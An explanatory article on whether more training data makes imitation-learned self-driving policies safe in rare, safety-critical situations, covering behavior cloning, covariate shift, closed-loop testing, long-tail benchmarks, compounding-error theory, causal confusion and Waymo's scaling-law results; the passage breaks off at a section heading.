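# Does more training data make imitation-learned driving policies safe in rare, safety-critical situations?

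## What is an imitation-learned driving policy, and how is it tested in rare situations?

A self-driving car's policy turns what the car perceives into its next movement. An imitation-learned policy is a neural network trained on recorded stretches of expert driving, called demonstrations. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles what the expert did in the same circumstances. The expert can be a human driver or an automated system that has already passed its tests. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network from 1989 that steered a vehicle along roads.

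Imitation learning is appealing because nobody has to write down what good driving is, which is very hard to do for a crowded city street. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) notes that human driving is easy to record at scale. A company with a fleet on the road adds to its record every day. It is much less obvious that a larger record will fix a policy's mistakes in the rare moments that cause crashes, although it is natural to hope that more examples of an odd situation will teach the policy to handle it. Part of the difficulty is defining a rare moment and deciding what counts as handling it.

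### One ten-second recording

*Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) used 10 million ten-second segments of driving, drawn from more than 100,000 miles that the robotaxi company Waymo's fleet drove in San Francisco. A segment might show the car approaching a junction where a delivery van has stopped half in its lane.

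The car takes 15 snapshots a second, so the segment holds 150. Each one contains the car's own position and heading, a box around every vehicle and pedestrian the perception system detected, and the state of the traffic lights, all aligned with a detailed map. The policy receives five groups of numbers: the car's own recent motion, the motion of other road users, points that trace the road layout, the signals, and points along the route that a navigation module picked.

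The route is an important input because the scene at a junction doesn't show whether the driver means to turn left. Without the route, several different actions can be correct for the same input. When Bronstein and colleagues withheld it, their simplest policy left the intended route in 9.6% of test segments, compared with 0.7% when the route was provided.

The policy outputs one small step. In Bronstein and colleagues' system, this is a change in position and heading. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used steering and acceleration instead. The recording contains positions but not actions, so both groups have to infer the expert's actions. Bronstein and colleagues subtract each state from the next. Lu and colleagues search for the steering and acceleration that, in a simple model of how a car moves, would have put the car's corners closest to their positions in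 the next snapshot.

Now the segment is a list of pairs, a state and what the expert did in it, and the simplest way to learn from such a list is behavior cloning (BC). It is ordinary supervised learning:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action that the expert $\pi_E$ took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives that action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximize the average logarithm of this probability. Steering is continuous, so strictly these are probability densities, but plain probabilities are simpler to illustrate. If the policy gave the expert's action a 50% chance, that moment contributes about −0.7 to the average. If it gave 1%, the moment contributes about −4.6, a much larger penalty.

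The formula averages over recorded moments, so a rare situation that fills 0.03% of the record supplies 0.03% of the terms. It has no term for collisions or anything else that happens after the action, so a wrong guess beside a parked van adds as much to the average as an equally surprising wrong guess on an empty road.

The policy's output must also allow for more than one reasonable action. Faced with the van, one expert waits and another pulls around it. A policy that minimizes the squared distance to the recorded actions will tend to average the two, which would steer the car roughly into the van's bumper. Bronstein and colleagues therefore have the network output a mixture of eight bell curves over possible actions, so that waiting and passing can both be likely while the actions between them stay unlikely.

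### Policies that start from objects and policies that start from images

The two Waymo policies above receive boxes with positions, which a separate perception system produces from camera and sensor data. An end-to-end policy skips that step and drives directly from camera images. The 2017 network of Codevilla and colleagues took a 200-by-88-pixel image and a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", and returned a steering angle and an acceleration. Current end-to-end policies may take images from eight cameras and return a planned path for the next five seconds.

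Research on data and safety uses both kinds of policy, and applying a result for one kind to the other requires further argument. If a policy that starts from objects hits a box in simulation, the box was in its input, so the policy failed to use that information correctly. An end-to-end policy that hits the box may not have detected it. This difference is large in the many rare situations that involve objects outside the standard categories, such as a flock of birds. End-to-end policies are also harder to test by letting them drive, because the simulator has to generate new camera images as soon as the car leaves the path that the real car took.

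### Open loop and closed loop

There are two basic ways to test a policy. An open-loop test feeds it recorded situations and compares its predictions with what the expert did. A closed-loop test has it drive a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next.

A policy might drive the ten-second segment almost perfectly but move the car one centimeter too far to the right at each of the 150 snapshots. In the open-loop test, each prediction starts from the expert's true position, so the average error is one centimeter, which is an excellent score. In the closed-loop test, each step starts where the last one ended, so the errors add up and the car finishes a meter and a half too far to the right, among the parked cars.

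A policy needs to steer back when it drifts, but experts rarely drift, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back. This mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the policy gets itself into is called covariate shift.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can also give opposite results for real systems. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) tests Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short piece of reasoning before it plans a path. (Its training includes reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure imitator.) Removing the written reasoning from the planner's input reduced open-loop error by 3.3% over 358 scenes. In closed loop, however, at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21 in 300 scenes, and the number of scenes passed fell from 252 to 243. Seo and Joa ran each scene once, so differences of this size could be due to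 chance. Still, anyone choosing by open-loop error alone would have picked the version that crashed more. Their own method, which adjusts the influence of the reasoning step by step, improved both measures, so the two can also improve together.

Some benchmarks fall in between. They check a planned path for collisions with the recorded traffic but don't let the policy re-plan from where it ends up. This catches a plan that runs into a truck, but not the centimeters of drift that accumulate as the policy drives.

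### What the other cars do

A closed-loop test needs other road users, and the easy way to provide them is log playback, in which they repeat their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues chose it because the recorded movements are real human behavior, and they kept segments to ten seconds so that the simulated car would not stray far from the recorded one. When the simulated car does stray, the other road users don't react. If the policy brakes earlier than the expert did, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and drives into it.

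The alternative is to use reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to what the car does and are often learned policies themselves. Bronstein and colleagues ran the same BC policy both ways on 4,406 crowded scenes, with the policy following a route that the expert had not taken. It collided in 32.3% of segments under log playback and in 17.2% when reactive agents replaced the eight nearest road users.

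So nearly half of the collisions disappeared without any change to the policy. The lower number is not necessarily the true one, because the reactive agents may get out of the way more readily than people would. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this "others always yield" bias in simulators. Collision rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their simulated traffic works the same way.

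### Which situations count as rare and safety-critical

Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are individually rare but together cause much of the danger. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a system for supervising a driving policy while it runs, rare interactions can dominate closed-loop safety even though the training data contain few of them.

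*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of difficult driving scenes, has a formal rule that an unusual object or event qualifies only if it leads to a real change in what the car does, such as braking, yielding or changing lanes. A man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement is rare but would not qualify, because the right response is to keep driving.

In practice there are three ways to find such cases, and most projects mix them.

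The first uses a difficulty score, a learned model's estimate of how likely a segment is to end in a collision or near-miss when a planner drives it in simulation. Lu and colleagues ranked 4 million segments by this score and built test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. They acknowledge that difficulty is a stand-in for rarity, which is hard to measure directly. The method scales to any amount of data, but the score depends on the planner used, and a policy that drives differently may fail on other segments.

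Researchers can also list the types of situation that worry them, then search for matches or build the scenes from scratch. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark used in *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), has 220 short routes through a simulated world, including unprotected turns and highway merges. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from real recorded scenes and adds road users, such as traffic police, that follow written role instructions. These tests are controlled and repeatable, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of.

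Finally, people can choose clips by watching the footage. They are good at recognizing strange scenes but far too slow to watch millions of miles, so they usually review what an automatic filter has selected. For nuReasoning, a vision-language model rated clips from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Experts reviewed only the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them as valid.

### A benchmark made of rare events

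The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (*WOD-E2E*; Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, about 2,000 of them for training. Ten of its eleven categories, including construction zones, cut-ins, debris on the road and cyclists who lose control nearby, have written search criteria or a theme. The last category contains segments that don't fit the other ten.

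A case study by Xu and colleagues gives a feel for the rarity. From 6.39 million miles of driving logs the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then accepted about 30% of what it had found. That leaves roughly one mile in 3,000, or 0.03%. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the official challenge page, has 0.003%, which the mileage does not support.)

In the test, a policy receives footage from eight cameras up to a critical moment, the car's recent motion, and a command to go straight, left or right. It must return 20 positions covering the next five seconds. The test is open-loop, but it measures more than the distance from the real car's path, because an emergency often has more than one good response. For each scene, human raters choose three different paths from a set of possible ones and score each from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a safety, legal or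 reaction-time fault and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must be decent.

The policy's path then earns a Rater Feedback Score according to how close it comes to a rated path. Around each of these lies a trust region. For a car at 11 meters per second or more, the region reaches 1 meter to either side and 4 meters ahead and behind at the three-second mark, and 1.8 and 7.2 meters at five seconds. Slower cars get smaller regions, down to half size. Inside the region the policy receives the full human mark. Outside, the mark shrinks quickly:

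$$\text{score} = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right)}$$

The Δ terms are the policy's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated path, and the τ terms are the limits of the region. If the raters gave a path 10 and the policy's plan is 1.2 meters to the side of it after three seconds, the exponent is 0.2 and the plan's score at that time is 6.3. No plan scores below 4. The final score averages the scores at three and five seconds, then averages the results across the eleven categories.

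Inside the region, though, a path 90 centimeters to either side of the best one earns the full 10, even if there is a cyclist on that side.

Scores have risen slightly. Poutine, the strongest of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues discuss, scored 7.986. In October 2026, Seo and Joa reported 8.135, compared with 8.079 for the best earlier published method. Waymo is not running a formal contest in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboard remains open.

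nuReasoning, a newer benchmark, is larger, with 20,000 clips from several American cities, and stricter about crashes. It gives points for progress, comfort and similarity to the expert, then multiplies the total by one factor for avoiding at-fault collisions and another for staying on the drivable surface, so a smooth, human-looking path cannot make up for causing a crash. Huang and colleagues say that their open-loop scoring cannot assess recovery from errors or the reactions of other drivers. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) adds a long-tail set from southwestern Germany. NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) also uses rare scenes, but it grades written explanations rather than driving.

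### Better, or safe enough?

The question of whether more data makes a driving policy safe can mean two things. The first is whether a policy trained on more data does better than the same policy trained on less, which any consistent test can answer, even a fairly crude one. The second is whether the policy is then good enough to drive on public streets, which requires a standard from outside the experiment.

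An imitation-learned policy can collide far more often than the expert it imitates. On a broad sample of San Francisco driving, the BC policy of Bronstein and colleagues, which was given its route, collided in 4.6% of ten-second segments, compared with 0.05% for the replayed expert. Log playback accounts for some of the policy's collisions, so the comparison slightly overstates the difference. But even if a much larger training set halved the policy's collision rate, which would be a good result, the policy would still collide 46 times as often as the expert.

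Rare situations make this worse, because most of the risk can come from a small share of the miles. If a dangerous situation comes up once every 3,000 miles and the policy crashes in one out of ten, that is one crash every 30,000 miles. Halving the failures would make it one every 60,000 miles, which is clearly better, but no one can determine from the experiment whether that rate is acceptable.

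Sun and colleagues tested how useful a high Rater Feedback Score is for answering the second question. For 151 scenes from the Waymo benchmark, they had people judge whether the difference between each planned path and the expert's added a new threat. It did in 65% of scenes for their own rebuild of Poutine and in 51% for RAP, another of the top-scoring methods. Even in the highest of ten score bands, 40% of the plans added a threat.

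These figures include every plausible threat the annotators saw, even possible future ones, and the 32 threat types include merely poor driving, so they are not crash rates. Collision threats appeared in 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's. Those rates are still alarming for two of the best planners on the leaderboard. Poutine had the more dangerous plans, even though it stayed closer to the expert's path on average.

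## Why might more demonstrations fail to make a policy safe?

Extra demonstrations mainly help a policy imitate the expert more closely, which, as Poutine's plans show, does not necessarily make it safer. Whether they also improve safety depends on why the policy fails. Its small errors may compound, dangerous situations may be too rare in the recordings, the policy may rely on a cue that works only in recordings, or the recordings may lack information the policy needs. More driving of the same kind helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

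### Small errors can compound

Under covariate shift, small errors can do more than add up. Each one can make the next more likely by taking the car further from anything in the demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that behavior cloning's worst-case total error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a convenient form of the result. Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean the car is off the road. Let $J$ be the expected total penalty, $\pi_E$ the expert and $\pi$ the policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

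As long as the policy has copied every action so far, it is where the expert would be and pays what the expert would pay. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by a given step is no more than the sum of its chances at each step so far, which is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the bound assumes that the policy is lost and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. So the extra cost at any one step is at most $T\epsilon$, and over the whole drive:

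$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{a mistake by step } t) \;\le\; T \cdot T\epsilon \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

If a policy has an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, so on average it could go wrong on up to 10 of those steps. At 15 snapshots a second, 100 steps take less than seven seconds.

A policy reaches this worst case if all its errors fall on the first step. If it gets that step wrong 10% of the time and would copy every later step perfectly, its average error rate is still 0.001, but in one drive out of ten it is lost from the start and incurs a cost at all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the extra cost is about 5 under the same assumptions.

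The extra cost depends largely on whether the policy can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake in a single step, $u$ is 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. But the expert can't undo a crash, so in that case $u$ can be as large as 100, which brings the bound back to 10.

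Some methods let the policy drive during training and match the states it visits to the expert's. Their worst-case extra cost also grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) bounds this extra cost at $2T\epsilon$, or 0.2 in the example (the 2 comes from how the paper scales rewards). It also shows that, for methods that only see the expert's states, the extra cost grows with $T^2$ on some problems.

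Comparing 10 with 0.2 makes the matching methods look better than they are, though, because $\epsilon$ has a different meaning in their bound. There it is the average difference per step between the policy's driving and the expert's, under whichever measure shows the largest difference. The policy that gets the first step wrong 10% of the time copies 99.9% of the expert's actions correctly, so its error under behavior cloning is close to zero. But it spends a tenth of its driving in states where the expert never goes, so its mismatch is about 0.1, and the matching bound for this policy is no better than the behavior cloning bound. The advantage of matching is that such a policy has a large training error, so training keeps adjusting it. Swamy and colleagues accordingly describe matching as a harder problem with stronger guarantees.

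### Is the quadratic bound too pessimistic?

It may be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed behavior cloning in its log-probability form. They consider the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole recording, instead of treating each step separately. With $n$ recordings, this chance is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the recordings are, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the learner can choose from. A departure costs at most $T$, so, leaving out constants:

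$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\lesssim\; T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The older analysis had $T^2$ instead of $T$. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the policy's normalized shortfall did not grow with task length. On this account, compounding error is a fairly ordinary problem, and doubling the data halves the bound.

The result needs a deterministic expert, a single network that handles every step, and a set of policies that includes the expert. Driving policies normally use one network throughout, but the other two conditions are doubtful. Human drivers aren't deterministic, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. The set of policies may not include the expert either, because a driver may react to a pedestrian's glance,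 and a policy that receives only bounding boxes can't reproduce that reaction. The experts in Foster and colleagues' robot and Atari experiments were trained policies, which are presumably much easier for a network to copy than a person is.

A policy practically never outputs exactly the expert's steering angle, so the chance of a mismatch is close to 100% at every step, and a bound based on that chance is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyzes the size of the error instead, and its result is worse than quadratic. Even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves, a smooth and deterministic policy can make exponentially larger errors in use than on the recordings.

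Simchowitz and colleagues' proof involves two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to determine which system the policy is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. Any policy that imitates well destabilizes one of the two. The researchers also show that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that uses only ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

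*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) provides formulas for estimating the value of extra data. The policy's error on the recordings shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$ as the amount of data $n$ grows, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the bad cases, driving for $T$ steps multiplies that error by at least $C^T$, with $C$ greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that $C$ is 1.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Over 100 steps the error grows about 131-fold, and offsetting that growth takes about 17,000 times as much data. Over 200 steps it takes about 300 million times as much.

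The theorems prove only that some system and some expert behave this way, and nobody has shown that a car does. A car doesn't drift back into its lane by itself, but a small steering error doesn't grow exponentially either.

Some remedies need little or no extra data. One is action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions before it observes its surroundings again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially in stable systems if the chunks are long enough. In a more general setting, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives a worst-case multiplier of roughly $2^T$ for policies that act on the current state alone and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for policies that commit to $k$ actions. For 100 steps and chunks of 25, chunking reduces the multiplier from about $10^{30}$ to about 460,000, which is still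 far too large to be a useful guarantee.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether enough data solves the problem. They used a simulated robot arm and wrote scripts that mimic human demonstrations, which let them generate new demonstrations throughout training. Even with this unlimited supply, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions, or half a second of movement, worked. Compounding errors are probably only part of the explanation, because the scripted movements follow a plan that can't be inferred from a single snapshot. When Park and Levine removed this dependence on earlier steps, the gap between the policies shrank but did not close.

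The remedy needs some thought before it is applied to driving. Going half a second without new observations matters little for a robot arm stacking blocks, but a car moving at 11 meters per second travels 5.5 meters in that time.

More data of the same kind reduces the errors that later compound, and all of these bounds shrink with them. But how quickly the errors grow depends instead on the vehicle, how the policy acts, and whether the demonstrations include any driving that starts slightly off course.

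### Rare events stay rare

Suppose a hazard, such as a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street, occurs once every 100,000 miles. A record of 5.6 million miles would contain about 56 examples. Driving twice as many cars for the same time would raise that to about 112, but it would also add another 5.6 million miles, almost all of them uneventful.

At an average of 20 miles an hour, the original record lasts about a billion seconds. If each of the 56 encounters takes ten seconds, together they fill 560 seconds, or one part in 1.8 million of the record. Even if the policy's loss were a hundred times higher than usual in every encounter, the average over the whole record would rise by less than 0.01%. Doubling the record doesn't change this share, so an engineer who watches the average loss wouldn't notice the problem at either size.

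More data can still help. A large network can learn to handle both ordinary driving and the wrong-way car, and it can learn more from 112 examples than from 56 even if their share of the average is the same. A bigger record also adds hazards that were missing altogether. If a hazard occurs at random, on average once in 10 million miles, there is a 57% chance that 5.6 million miles contain no example of it. Doubling the mileage cuts this to 33%. But there are many such hazards, and one that occurs once in 100 million miles will most likely be missing from both records.

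Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that more data can even do harm. Most real driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and the rest is a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events. If collecting more data adds routine driving faster than it adds variety, routine driving can increasingly dominate what the policy learns.

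How much data would it take to make real progress? Assume that error follows a power law, $E(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ is a constant. To halve the error, the data must grow by a factor of

$$2^{1/\alpha}$$

With an exponent of 0.5, that takes four times as much data, or 22.4 million miles instead of 5.6 million. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as much, or 5.7 billion miles. Both exponents are illustrative rather than measured. A large fleet could record 22.4 million miles without much trouble, but recording 5.7 billion would be much harder.

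Halving may not be nearly enough. If collisions followed the power law with an exponent of 0.5, closing the 92-fold gap between Bronstein and colleagues' policy and its expert would take about 8,500 times as much data. They might not follow it, because a curve fitted to average error mostly describes uneventful driving. Error in one rare kind of situation might fall faster or slower, and it is hard to tell which from 56 examples.

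Extra driving does help with scarcity, but how much is needed depends almost entirely on the exponent. It is also inefficient, since the fleet has to record 100,000 miles for each new example of a wrong-way car. Searching the existing record for such cases and showing them to the policy more often would be much cheaper, if this works.

### Cues that work only in recordings

Even with plenty of examples, a policy can learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a policy can predict braking very well from the light, so it scores well even on recordings it hasn't seen before. On the road, it never brakes for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A policy that can't see the dashboard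 drives better, even though it has less information.

The policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion. More recordings don't help, because the light comes on with the brakes in those too. The data would have to include cases in which the light comes on without braking, or the driver brakes without the light. For example, someone could switch the light on by hand and observe that the driver doesn't brake.

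De Haan and colleagues tested this effect by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input in standard control tasks, including the video game Pong and a simulated hopping robot. A comparison policy received random noise instead or, in the video games, the original image. Both policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policy approached the expert's performance. The policy given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, it played worse than the comparison policy even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

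The previous action is an important case because it predicts the current one so well. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a fifteenth of a second ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy's reliance on this cue the copycat problem, and it can affect any policy that receives its own recent motion as input. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which another group trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. The policy that received the car's past path had lower prediction error on held-out data, yet it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without it. Results varied widely between runs, but the policy that received the past path also did worse on distance driven and human interventions.

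### The 2019 experiment in which more data made driving worse

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues looked for these problems in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded more than 400 hours of driving in one simulated town by an automated expert with full information about where everything was, and kept a clean set of 100 hours. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of this data, using four random seeds for each amount. Each policy received a single camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and had to reach a destination in time without a significant collision. The tests covered empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic.

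The policies trained on 10 hours of data did best in most conditions. The smaller dataset's advantage was clearest in dense traffic and in towns or weather absent from the training data, where one would most want extra data to help. Dense traffic was still difficult for every policy. The best design, trained on 10 hours, completed 97% of drives in empty streets but only 42% in dense traffic, and 24% when the town and weather were also new.

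Part of the trouble was what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. When the expert's car is stationary, such as at a red light, it is nearly always still stationary a moment later. Low speed therefore strongly predicts that the expert won't accelerate. A policy that learns this rule stops at the light and never starts again. The researchers counted drives that timed out after the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

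Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image partly fixed the problem by making the network use more information from the scene. This raised success in dense traffic from 28% to 42% in familiar conditions and from 13% to 24% in new ones, though some cars still got stuck.

The experiment is old, and its design limits how well its results apply to a modern fleet. The town had only 2.9 kilometers of road, so the extra 90 hours covered the same few streets, whereas a real fleet keeps finding new ones. The random seed alone could reportedly change success rates in traffic by up to 42%, and four training runs are too few to average that out well.

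Codevilla and colleagues blamed biases in their data, but Park and Levine also found that more demonstrations could make policies worse when they drew small and large sets from exactly the same source. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse on one task than policies trained on 10,000, and on another task 30,000 did worse than 10,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, and networks four times larger did not remove them. Park and Levine have no firm explanation. One of their guesses is that a policy that has nearly memorized a small set follows the closest demonstration faithfully and so stays in situations similar to those it was trained on.

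Park and Levine also found that misleading inputs still matter when data are unlimited. Policies that received a history of past states fit the demonstrations better but performed worse. In another test, they changed only the scale of some inputs, which neither added nor removed information. Errors on the demonstrations were almost identical, but success at the task differed substantially. Many policies can fit the same demonstrations equally well, and training on more demonstrations from the same source won't necessarily produce one that behaves sensibly in other situations.

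All of this evidence comes from robot arms with scripted teachers, so it shows that the effect can occur without biased data, but not that it occurs in current driving policies. Recent driving papers do treat the underlying problem as unsolved. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that use the car's own motion as a shortcut instead of understanding the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites findings that a policy can score competitively using only its own motion and navigation command, and calls shortcut learning an open challenge. It also questions whether driving models that reason in words have avoided the problem or learned new shortcuts in the language.

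*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the drop in performance when end-to-end policies move from open-loop tests to closed-loop driving to causal confusion. It proposes taking part of the training signal from what the car perceives instead of from the expert's path. The resulting policy succeeded on 48.64% of Bench2Drive routes, which the paper reports is well ahead of earlier methods, but it still failed to finish or drove badly on about half the routes.

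More demonstrations can stop a policy from relying on a misleading cue only if they include situations where the cue doesn't predict what the driver does. A fleet that expands to new cities may happen to record such situations, for example many more cars pulling away from a standstill, but more hours on familiar streets probably won't add enough of them.

### What the demonstrations leave out

Recordings of good drivers contain few crashes and few recoveries. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) reports that a cloned policy got into trouble in the same place where its demonstrations were recorded, but on different days. This happened in situations that were less common in the data than open space and correct perception. The policy's errors could then grow because it had not learned how to recover.

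More hours of careful driving in the middle of the lane do very little to make a policy safe in dangerous situations, because they only show more precisely what the expert does in the middle of the lane. De Haan and colleagues also point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

Theoretical work also shows that a different kind of data can limit compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. Zhang and colleagues get a similar guarantee by adding random noise to the expert's controls while the expert drives, so that the recordings include corrections.

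But corrections alone don't solve every problem. Codevilla and colleagues also added noise to their expert's controls, and their policies still got stuck at traffic lights.

A very large fleet will record some near misses and recoveries by chance. But behavior cloning copies everything in the record, so unless someone separates the good driving from the bad, the policy learns both a skillful emergency stop and the inattention that made it necessary.

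Demonstrations also contain no information about which errors are dangerous. A policy that reacts 0.3 seconds later than the expert does no harm when a light turns green and the road ahead is clear. If the car is moving at 11 meters per second toward a stopped truck, the same delay means the car travels 3.3 meters farther before it starts to brake.

A perfect copy of the expert wouldn't need information about which errors are dangerous. A real policy always has some error left, and where that error occurs matters a great deal. If the expert always leaves 1.5 meters when passing a cyclist, more recordings will establish that distance more firmly, but they won't show how much more dangerous it is to leave 50 centimeters than 1.2 meters. That information has to come from another source, such as a simulator in which the policy can hit things, or a person who specifies what counts as a failure.

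## How much does driving improve as the training data grow?

Theory doesn't establish how much data a better policy needs, because that depends on how fast errors fall as the training data grow. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure this rate by training the same kind of policy on different amounts of driving data. The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving, far more than earlier scaling studies of self-driving cars.

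### Waymo's 5.6 million miles

Human safety drivers drove the 5.6 million miles in this record, in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The researchers left out all automated driving, removed duplicates and cut the rest into 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds. Each segment yields about nine training examples, each with five seconds of history and the 11 seconds that followed. The examples start 1.5 seconds apart, so neighboring ones share most of their content.

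The network takes objects as input instead of camera images. It predicts the movements of eight road users together, choosing each one's next small step from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Its training loss is the negative of the behavior cloning objective, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss covers the road users around the expert's car as well as the car itself.

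### Splitting a fixed amount of computation

The compute needed for training grows roughly with the size of the network multiplied by the number of examples it processes. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the network therefore means halving the examples. The best size is large enough to represent all the ways people drive, but small enough that the network can be trained on enough examples to learn them.

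To find how the best network size changes as the computing budget grows, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Each network used one of seven computing budgets. When loss is plotted against network size (on a logarithmic scale), the results for each budget form a U. The researchers fitted a parabola to each U to find its lowest point, which gives the best size for that budget.

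They describe the loss with this formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training examples. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what drivers will do. Suppose the three terms are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the loss is 1.6. Unlimited data would remove only the last 0.2, and reducing the loss below 1.4 would require a larger network.

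The formula also explains why the network and the data should grow together. At the best split, moving a little computation from the network to the data leaves the loss unchanged. Making the network 1% smaller raises the second term by about $\alpha$ percent, while processing 1% more examples lowers the third term by about $\beta$ percent. The two effects cancel when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

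So the two terms stay in the same proportion at every budget, which means that $N$ has to grow like $D^{\beta/\alpha}$.

In Waymo's experiment, the best number of parameters grew like $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples like $C^{0.44}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, it is best to use about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. (The exponents have margins of ±0.08 and ±0.06, so 3.5 times the parameters or 3.2 times the examples would also fit the results.) Training on twice as many examples, with computation still split in the best way between parameters and examples, takes a network 2.7 times as large and 4.8 times the computation. Doubling the data without enlarging the network will bring a smaller gain.

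$D$ counts the examples the network processes, not the miles the fleet drives. The researchers varied it by training for more or fewer steps on the same collection of 5.6 million miles. Even a short run presumably drew on all parts of that collection, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a fleet that has driven one million miles with one that has driven five million.

The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation, so they used far more of that computation on data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because unusual situations make up a small share of driving records.

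### From prediction to driving

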